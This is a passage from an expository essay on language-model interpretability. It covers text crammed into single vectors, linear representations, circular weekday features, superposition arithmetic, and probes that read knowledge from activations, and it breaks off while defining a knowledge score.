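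The theorems rule out only exact matches. Adding 0.0000001 to one number in an activation would normally also give an activation that no prompt matches exactly, but the model would almost certainly behave as before. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. Their proofs also don't cover rounding, though they found similar results in a model with 4-bit numbers. Rounding limits the number of possible activations, and there are more possible long prompts than activations, so counting alone can't show that there is any activation no prompt can produce.

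Even an exact proof that no prompt produces a steered activation would not show that the activation holds a concept language cannot express. A random steering vector also produces an activation that no prompt does, and there is no reason to think that activation represents a concept. A text can also specify a steered activation without being a prompt that produces it. For example, the instruction "Run the model on this prompt, then add the average activation on these prompts minus the average on those" specifies one once it lists the prompts, the layer and the strength of the steering. In these experiments, the intended effect of the steering was easy to describe in words too.

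### How much text can one vector hold?

A text can fully express the content of an input vector that matches no token. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one extra vector before a text. They left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted only the vector, for up to 5,000 steps, to help the model predict each token of the text. They used a separate vector for each text.

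With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to predict passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99% accuracy. The result was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model was not simply remembering its training data. For random words the maximum was 792 tokens. The limit seems to depend on how unpredictable a text is, not on how long it is. Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed:

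information gain = (bits needed to predict the text without the vector) − (bits needed with it)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain averaged about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words, which is around 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector takes up in memory. The original text would take up about four-fifths as much space as the vector.

The 99% figure also overstates how well the method works. The researchers gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so one mistake could not lead to another. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that average accuracy at 1,568 tokens fell to about 40% when the model generated the text by itself. In many failed cases the first or second token was wrong, which caused errors in the rest of the text. The paper's own method adds one token at a time and continues only when the model can reproduce the whole text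 so far. It stored an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors.

This is strong evidence for the storage claim, but only for vectors that an algorithm built for the purpose. The capacity also depends on the model that reads the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Qwen3 8B and briefly retrained it, one vector could hold 119 tokens, compared with 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36.

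Very different vectors can store the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues started from different random values for the same text, they got vectors that were often about as far apart as vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two of these vectors did not reproduce the text perfectly. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), which trained input vectors to make a model produce many tokens in a single pass, also notes this scatter. A large distance between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that their content differs, and this also applies to distances between steered and natural activations.

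A model may not be able to use a text stored in a vector as it would use the text itself. Tarasov and colleagues placed vectors storing short passages before the passages themselves and asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose the most likely continuation. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (guessing would give 25%), even though it could still read the original text. On a test that required written answers, models given these vectors could not produce valid ones. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

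## Is each concept a single direction?

Many concepts seem to be single directions, at least approximately. Researchers have found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and many other properties, but they have also found weekdays arranged in a circle and quantities arranged along curves. These shapes make activations harder to read and steer. Language can still express the concepts, because people can write a position on a circle or curve as one or two numbers.

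### Two parts of the hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* proposes that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature. A feature is a property of the text, such as being about cats. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the hypothesis as

f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_m(x) a_m

Here f(x) is the activation for a text x, z_i(x) is the strength of feature i in that text, and a_i is the vector that represents the feature. They call this property linear representation. They separate it from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear probe can recover each feature. For every feature there must be a probe vector b_i such that

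|b_i · f(x) − z_i(x)| < ε

where ε is a small error.

The vector that represents a feature can differ from the vector that detects it. Suppose d = 2, and the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 1 gives the activation (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of this activation with the cat vector is 2.6, which is too high because the happy vector points partly in the same direction. The probe vector (1, −0.75) detects the cat strength correctly because it is perpendicular to the happy vector, and its dot product with the activation is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.

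A model can also have linear representation without linear accessibility. For example, a third feature, "sad", could have the vector (1.6, 0.8), which is the sum of the vectors for "cat" and "happy". If each text has only one of the three features, with a strength of 1, the three activations are different points and are easy to tell apart. But a linear probe for "sad" has to give 0 for both "cat" and "happy", so it also gives 0 for "sad". Accessibility matters because each layer begins with linear operations and can pick up a linearly accessible feature in one step. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility takes more dimensions than linear representation alone.

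Both parts of the hypothesis are about how a model stores a feature, not whether language can express it. A feature with its own direction could have no name in any language, and a model could store a concept that does have a name, such as "Monday", in a more complicated way.

### From word arithmetic to a formal account

The idea goes back to experiments with word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman". The result was very close to the vector for "queen". They also wrote 8,000 grammar questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", and answered almost 40% of them correctly with the same kind of arithmetic. Guessing would get a small fraction of 1% right. The computed vector need not match any word's vector exactly, so they chose the word whose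 vector pointed in the most similar direction. They treated the remaining difference as error, not as a meaning between words.

The pattern was less general than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test but less than 30% on a larger one. The hypothesis became popular under that name after Elhage and colleagues stated it in 2022. Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used the name that year and 447 in 2025.

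Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses of "linear" used in this literature. The contrast between male and female is linear in the subspace sense if the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". It is linear in the measurement sense if a linear probe can read it from an activation, and in the intervention sense if adding a vector to the activation changes it without changing other concepts.

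Park and colleagues proved how these senses are connected. The link between subspace and measurement follows from the way a model computes its output. Since a token's score is w · h, its unembedding row times the final activation, softmax gives

log [p("queen") / p("king")] = (w_queen − w_king) · h

If the difference between the two rows points in the same direction g for every male–female pair, then g · h sets the odds for all these pairs, apart from a positive scale factor for each, so a probe along g measures the concept. Researchers found such directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

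These proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. The survey also separates the claim that all features are directions, which one counterexample can refute, from the claim that some are, which hardly any result could refute. It recommends that every claim specify the model, layer, feature and data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

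Whether a concept appears to be a single direction can depend on which concept researchers test for. In one of the survey's examples, researchers trained probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for whether a piece was "mine" or "yours" were right 99% of the time, while probes for whether it was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. The black-or-white results alone might have suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear way. Any player would understand the concept the model used, even though the researchers first looked for a different one.

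### Weekdays as angles

No single direction can represent the order of the week properly. If the days lay along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two would be farthest apart, although Monday follows Sunday. On a circle every day has the right neighbours. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day n at

(cos(360° × n/7), sin(360° × n/7))

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and each day is 51.4° further around the circle than the one before, so adding days means rotating by 51.4° per day. For example, Saturday is at 257.1°, and adding four days rotates it another 205.7°, to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the angle for Wednesday.

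Locating a point on a circle takes two coordinates, but two coordinates could also be two separate one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a feature as reducible if shifting and rotating its axes can split it into either statistically independent parts or parts that are never active together, and as irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds, if each had its own direction, would be parts that are never active together. The weekday circle does not split so easily, because the first coordinate restricts the second. If the first is 0.62, the day must be Tuesday or Sunday, so the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78.

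In practice, features meet the definition to varying degrees. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the two coordinates of the weekday feature shared an estimated 0.95 bits of information even at the rotation where they shared the least, whereas independent coordinates would share none. Engels and colleagues found this feature by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They also found circles for months and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

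Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle is weak evidence that a model computes with it. The researchers therefore tested the two larger models by editing their activations. They trained a probe to find the circle in the activation at the weekday's token, moved the point on the circle to another day, and set the rest of that activation to its average across the prompts. If the circle held the information the model needed, the answer should change to match the new day.

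In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.58 higher than the old one on average, a gap that makes one token about 13 times as likely as another. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. This is good evidence that some models calculate with a two-dimensional feature, although that feature represents only the day of the week.

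### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Only seven points on the circle have names, but English can describe the points between them. Suppose each day's angle stands for noon on that day. An angle 10° past Monday would then mean 24 × 10/51.4 ≈ 4.7 hours later, or about 4:40 p.m. on Monday. English has no single word for that time, but the phrase "4:40 p.m. on Monday" describes it, and adding seconds would describe the angle more exactly. Someone who did not know what the angle stood for could still say "a fifth of the way from Monday to Tuesday".

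Engels and colleagues found a hint that Mistral uses the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Its activations for "very early" on a given day lay slightly towards the previous day, and those for "very late" slightly towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between them. The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output.

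Clock times shifted the weekday activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, midnight would be about 26° from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the time of day mainly along a separate axis, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the ring. For a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it in the off-ring direction that separated late from early times changed it by one to two hours.

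Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days on the ring either. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured one day. The activations moved mainly along the lines from the centre of the ring to the days, not around the ring between them. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, weekday activations also clustered at the seven days. Some quantity that Gupta and colleagues didn't test might still occupy the space between days. On the present evidence, though, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is more like the steered activations that match no prompt than like a concept the model represents but can't put into words.

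The circles also seem to come from ordinary patterns in human writing. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured how often pairs of months occur near each other in text. The frequency depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the calendar. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the strength of their association is approximately

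log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

In a table of these values for the twelve months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The components of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The largest pair completes one cycle a year, and the months lie on a circle when that pair is used as coordinates.

Karkada and colleagues proved that simple word vectors learn this circular arrangement, and their predictions also matched the activations of large language models. In word vectors, the circle remained even when they removed all sentences that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from those among musical chords. A strange shape inside a model can therefore reflect patterns in how people use words.

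### Quantities on a curve

Some quantities in a model take many values, and a straight line is not always the best way to store them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in the current line of fixed-width text so that it can break the line before it gets too long. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in that count, but this doesn't prove that the model stores the count along one direction.

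In Garg and colleagues' terms, the count is linearly accessible to a good approximation, but the model does not represent it as multiples of one vector. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, which needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. The curve is like a spiral staircase, where height alone tells you how many steps you have climbed even though the staircase is not a vertical line.

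The curve is a compromise between a single line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use up a lot of space. Ten features from a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder covered the curve in overlapping stretches, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes this tiling as one of two ways sparse autoencoders can capture a curved feature. The other is a small group of directions that together span the whole curve. Someone who looked at the ten features one at a time might mistake these parts of one familiar quantity for ten obscure concepts.

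Interventions showed that the model uses the curve. At the end of a 42-character line, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represented the count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next. The stored count is fairly rough. Probes trained to identify it were typically off by about five characters, so the phrase "about 42 characters" is as precise as anything they could recover.

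*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.2 1B represents two quantities that can vary continuously, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The researchers gave the model long lists of random whole numbers drawn from such a distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of the distribution a belief. Activations for different means lay along one curve, and activations for different standard deviations lay along another.

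Probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last layer tested. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for means close to them, so no single direction separated means across the whole range. Steering activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 also made the model's predictions spread out far too widely by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

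A circle shows why this happens. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both 1 unit from the centre, but the point halfway between them on a straight line, (0.5, 0.5), is only about 0.71 units away. If the angle represented the mean and the distance from the centre represented the spread, steering along that line would change both.

The model's estimate might be 437 with a standard deviation of 96, which falls between everyday words like "medium" and "large", but we can state it in numbers. This experiment and the one on line lengths support the storage claim, because the activations hold graded quantities that may not show in the next token. They give little support to the unnamed-concept claim, but they were not a fair test of it, since the researchers chose quantities they already knew how to measure.

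A better candidate for an inexpressible concept would be a curve or circle that a model uses and nobody can identify. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 without deciding in advance what to look for, and were surprised by how few interpretable multi-dimensional features they found. They were unsure whether such features are rare, whether their method had missed those with more than two dimensions, or whether they had failed to understand some of the high-scoring groups. The unexplained groups might contain concepts without names, but nobody has shown that they do.

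### Directions that change meaning

Translating activations is even harder if a direction means different things at different times. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. On new questions, false answers lay closer to the "true" end of the probe's direction than true answers did.

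The probe might simply have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, the researchers trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day. They measured it by the margin

sum over questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

which is positive when the probe ranks the answers correctly overall and negative when it reverses them. The margin for basic science questions stayed positive throughout long conversations. But after a role-play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god, the margin for questions on those subjects became negative. The same happened with questions about the model's consciousness after a conversation on that topic. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side.

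Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model played a part. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role the model is playing, not a change in what it knows. On that reading, the direction stands for something like "true according to the character speaking". They tested only a few conversations, and they measured the direction after the model had received an answer, so the results don't show that the direction caused the model's answers. In separate experiments, steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

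A dictionary with one fixed English label for each direction would therefore sometimes be wrong. The word "I" poses the same problem, because it refers to a different person whenever the speaker changes. Translators handle this by keeping track of who is speaking, and a method for translating activations may also have to keep track of context.

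## How can a vector hold more concepts than it has dimensions?

A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can use each of these directions to represent a different feature, as long as only a few features are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition. It explains how an activation of 4,096 numbers could represent concepts from a set of a million, but it gives no reason to think that any of them is hard to put into words.

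### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, which gives a readout for each feature. The bias b adds a constant to each readout. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero.

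In the artificial data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues argue that real features are sparse too, since most tokens have nothing to do with, say, Martin Luther King.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the features opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the sign of h shows which one it is. If both are active with the same strength, they cancel out and the network detects neither. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the average squared error of sharing the dimension with that of storing only one feature, for independent features that are either 0 or 1. If each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, because errors occur only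 when both are active. Storing only one feature gives an error of 0.01, 50 times as large. Sharing is worse if each feature is active more than half the time.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were not sparse, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs with opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

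Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readouts before the bias are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a bias of −0.31 removes the interference from the two neighbours. The bias also lowers the correct readout to 0.69. Making every direction about 20% longer and changing the bias to −0.45 can correct this. A strength of 1 then gives a readout of 1, but a strength of 0.5 gives only 0.28.

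Errors can be worse when two features are active at once. With the original lengths and a bias of −0.31, suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1. They largely cancel each other, but both point partly towards feature 2, which lies between them. The output is 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for everything else, so the network misses both active features and detects an inactive one. If features 1 and 2 are active instead, the output is exactly right, because neighbours strengthen each other by as much as the bias subtracts.

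Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse those features were. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model.

### Room for millions, but not all at once

The typical dot product of 0.016 between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose 20 features are active with strength 1, and a probe reads the direction of another feature that is inactive. Each active feature adds about 1/64 to the readout or subtracts it. These contributions partly cancel, so their typical total is

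√20 / 64 ≈ 0.07

An active feature would give a readout near 1, so a threshold of 0.5 easily separates active from inactive features. Interference would have to reach seven times its typical size to push an inactive feature over the threshold, which would almost never happen even with a million features. With 200 active features, though, the typical interference is 0.22, and about 12,000 of the million features would wrongly cross the threshold.

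The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues use a standard result that the dot product of two random directions exceeds μ in size with a probability of at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). Since m directions form about m²/2 pairs, a set in which no pair exceeds μ must exist whenever

m < exp(dμ²/4)

For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling d raises the number to about 780 million. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) cautions that such counts show that these directions can exist, not that a trained model uses them all.

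### How many dimensions does a readout need?

The number of dimensions a model needs depends on how it reads the features. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number that can be active at once. If any method of decoding is allowed, results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements, show that a width of the order of

d ≈ k log(m/k)

is enough. The decoder considers every list of feature strengths that could have produced the activation, and chooses the one with the smallest total strength. If each feature must instead have a linear probe, Garg and colleagues proved that a width of the order of

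d ≈ k² log m

is enough, and that one can't do much better.

For a million features with 20 active, the first formula gives about 220 dimensions and the second about 5,500, before multiplying by constants that the theorems don't specify. In both formulas, the total number of features matters much less than the number active at once. Increasing the total from a million to a billion raises the second figure by only half, while doubling the number active from 20 to 40 quadruples it.

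The k² appears because interference adds up across the active features. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features with strengths of at most 1 cause an error of at most ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once d is on the order of (k/ε)² log m.

Garg and colleagues show that a much smaller width would fail, even if each feature's probe can differ from the vector that represents it. They consider a table in which row i shows how strongly the probe for feature i responds to each of the m features. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others close to 0. The table's rank is at most d, but a table this close to the identity matrix must have a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes. This produces so many interfering pairs that some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other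 features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so a text in which those k features are active together would produce too large an error.

These theorems cover every possible combination of active features. With the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof, guaranteeing errors below 0.5 for a million features with 20 active would take about 88,000 dimensions. The earlier estimate of 0.07 for 4,096 dimensions is much more favourable because it assumes that interference mostly cancels. A trained model needs to handle only the combinations that occur in text, so it could keep features that often appear together from interfering with each other.

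Compressed sensing probably overestimates how many features a transformer can store, because it recovers them by solving an optimisation problem. A layer's neurons work more like linear probes with a bias and an activation function, and Garg and colleagues show that these additions do not greatly increase the number of features a model can store.

Computing new features is harder than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks in which each output detects whether two particular features are both present. If a network of width d with a fixed number of layers must be able to learn any assignment of feature pairs to outputs, it can have at most on the order of d²/log d outputs. For d = 4,096, that is about two million, again ignoring constants. A network built for one particular assignment may manage more.

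Training does not always find such shared computations. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then traced this advantage to unintended mixing of features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did produce sharing on the corrected task by penalising large errors more heavily during training. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

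### Do trained language models use superposition?

A model with d = 4,096 has a separate embedding for each of about 100,000 tokens, and someone with the embedding table can tell from the first state of the residual stream which token was read. The 4,096 dimensions therefore hold about 100,000 recoverable features, but this is the easiest case because only one of them is active at each position.

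Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect superposition with scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, or prediction error, falls predictably as the model grows. In their version of the toy model, the loss depended on how common the missing features were if the network stored only the most common ones. If the network stored all the features with some overlap, most of the loss came from interference. The average squared overlap between nearly perpendicular directions is about 1/d for a model of width d, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

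Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted 1/d.

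This evidence is suggestive, but random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers contributes to the loss. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements cover only the output matrix, not the middle of the network. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) also connects superposition with the speed of learning, but in a small model that learns to imitate another.

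In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the angles between token embeddings in dozens of open models. Most embeddings were nearly perpendicular in one group of models, while the average cosine similarity in the other group was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Guha concludes that the second group does not use superposition for its embeddings. That conclusion may be too strong, because Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes can read features accurately even when the features' vectors point in almost the same direction. This can happen if all the vectors share one large component that the probes ignore.

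The evidence for more abstract features is less direct. Much of it comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would the choice of coordinates. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two perpendicular features each have their own neuron. Rotating the features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular. Polysemantic neurons can also form by chance in networks with enough neurons for every feature. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that many neurons that respond to both meanings of "bank" are responding to the word itself, and that only a small share of the overlap reflects compressed concepts.

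In a 2023 study of Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons' outputs distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. We would expect this pattern from superposition, but Shi and colleagues note that Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

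Sparse autoencoders have produced dictionaries with millions of directions for activations with thousands of dimensions. Researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it, so its size doesn't show how many features the model has. The directions also aren't always close to perpendicular. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) studied a dictionary of 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B and found that the directions overlapped most when training did not penalise overlap. When they added a penalty and adapted the model to the new dictionary, they could edit features with fewer side effects. In a maths problem about a letter-writer named Mike, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer.

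Some overlap may be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks like the toy model on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage. Words that often occur together could get overlapping directions, so "December" strengthened the readout for "Christmas", much as neighbours in the pentagon strengthen each other. The months formed a circle, as they do in language models. This happened mainly when the vector was short or when training discouraged large weights, as language-model training often does. Features in real models may therefore overlap much more than random directions would, without being harder for the model to use.

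*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, which is fair for abstract features in the middle layers. To settle the question, researchers would need to use a single decoder to recover more known features from one layer than the layer has dimensions. They would probably succeed, because a model has to distinguish so many people, places and subjects.

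### Many features do not mean nameless ones

Liu and colleagues studied features that are tokens, and the features in Prieto and colleagues' experiments are words such as "sun", "code" and "January". These features are in superposition and already have names.

Counting features gives a better argument for the unnamed-concept claim, but doesn't prove it. If a model had ten million features and English had one million words, most features could not have a word to themselves. But people name most things with several words, such as "Martin Luther King", and a feature for every person on Wikipedia would add many features and no unfamiliar concepts. Elhage and colleagues do allow for features that people might not understand at first. They suggest that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might discover an important chemical structure that is new to scientists. Superposition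 leaves room for such features, but researchers would have to study a language model's features to learn whether it has any.

The inexpressibility claim gets even less support, because a limited vocabulary can also produce a huge number of descriptions. There are about 4 × 10^101 ways to choose 20 active features from a million. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^105 sequences of 21 tokens, enough to give every choice its own sequence. Including each feature's strength to two digits would take 29 tokens. These sequences would be a code rather than readable English, but if each feature took ten words to describe, a list of all 20 would be 200 words long. So if an activation is a sum of describable features, text can describe the activation too. For the claim to hold, there would have to be at least one feature that no text could describe, or some part of the activation that is not made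 of features.

Superposition lets a model use an activation's bits to pick a few features from a very long list, but as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't increase the number of bits the activation can hold. If thousands of unrelated features were active at once, interference would make them hard for the next layer to read, so an activation is unlikely to contain a vast number of ideas that the model can use at the same time.

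Interference can also make an activation seem to contain more features than it does. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together produced a readout for feature 2, which was absent. Similarly, a researcher who finds faint traces of many features in an activation may be seeing the overlaps of a few strong ones. Interference also creates spurious connections between features in different layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections a central issue for understanding a model's computation as a whole, beyond single examples.

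## What do trained probes show that models know but do not say?

Probes can often recover a correct answer from the activations of a model that gives a wrong one, which is the main evidence that models know things they don't say. But recent experiments suggest that much of this information also appears in the model's output probabilities, or in its answers when it can reason first. Probes also depend on labels that people supply, so they can't show that a model has concepts people lack.

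### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations reveal that a text is about spiders. The researcher collects 1,000 texts about spiders and 1,000 about other things, labels them 1 and 0, runs each through the model, and saves the activation at one layer and one token position. A program then looks for a vector w and a number b such that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

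is close to 1 for the spider texts and close to 0 for the others. The model's own weights stay as they were.

Say the program is trying w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −1.6. The activation (3, 1, −2) has a dot product of 2.6 with w. Adding b gives 1, so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. For the activation (0, 1, 4), the dot product is 0.8, adding b gives −0.8, and p ≈ 0.31. The penalty for an example is −ln p if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if its label is 0. If the first text is about spiders and the second is not, the penalties are 0.31 and 0.37. The program then adjusts w and b to reduce the total penalty.

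With 4,096 numbers in w and only 2,000 examples, a probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so only its results on new texts are informative. Researchers often report these results as an AUC (or AUROC), which is the chance that a random spider text gets a higher score than a random text about something else. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUC even if it scores every text above 0.5.

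### The board inside Othello-GPT

A well-known early example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, although its training data included neither the rules nor a board. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position.

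*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) gives the model's vocabulary as 60 moves, so one output token carries at most 5.9 bits. It can take up to 64 × log₂ 3 ≈ 101 bits to specify whether each of 64 squares is empty, black or white. The result therefore supports the storage claim. It also supports the weaker version of the unspoken-content claim, since the model uses the board but outputs only moves, even though the board could be written down in 64 characters.

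### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied models that could have answered in words, unlike Othello-GPT, which has no way to describe the board. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 factual questions each, on who someone married, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician, and which company makes a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing.

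They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For one question,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

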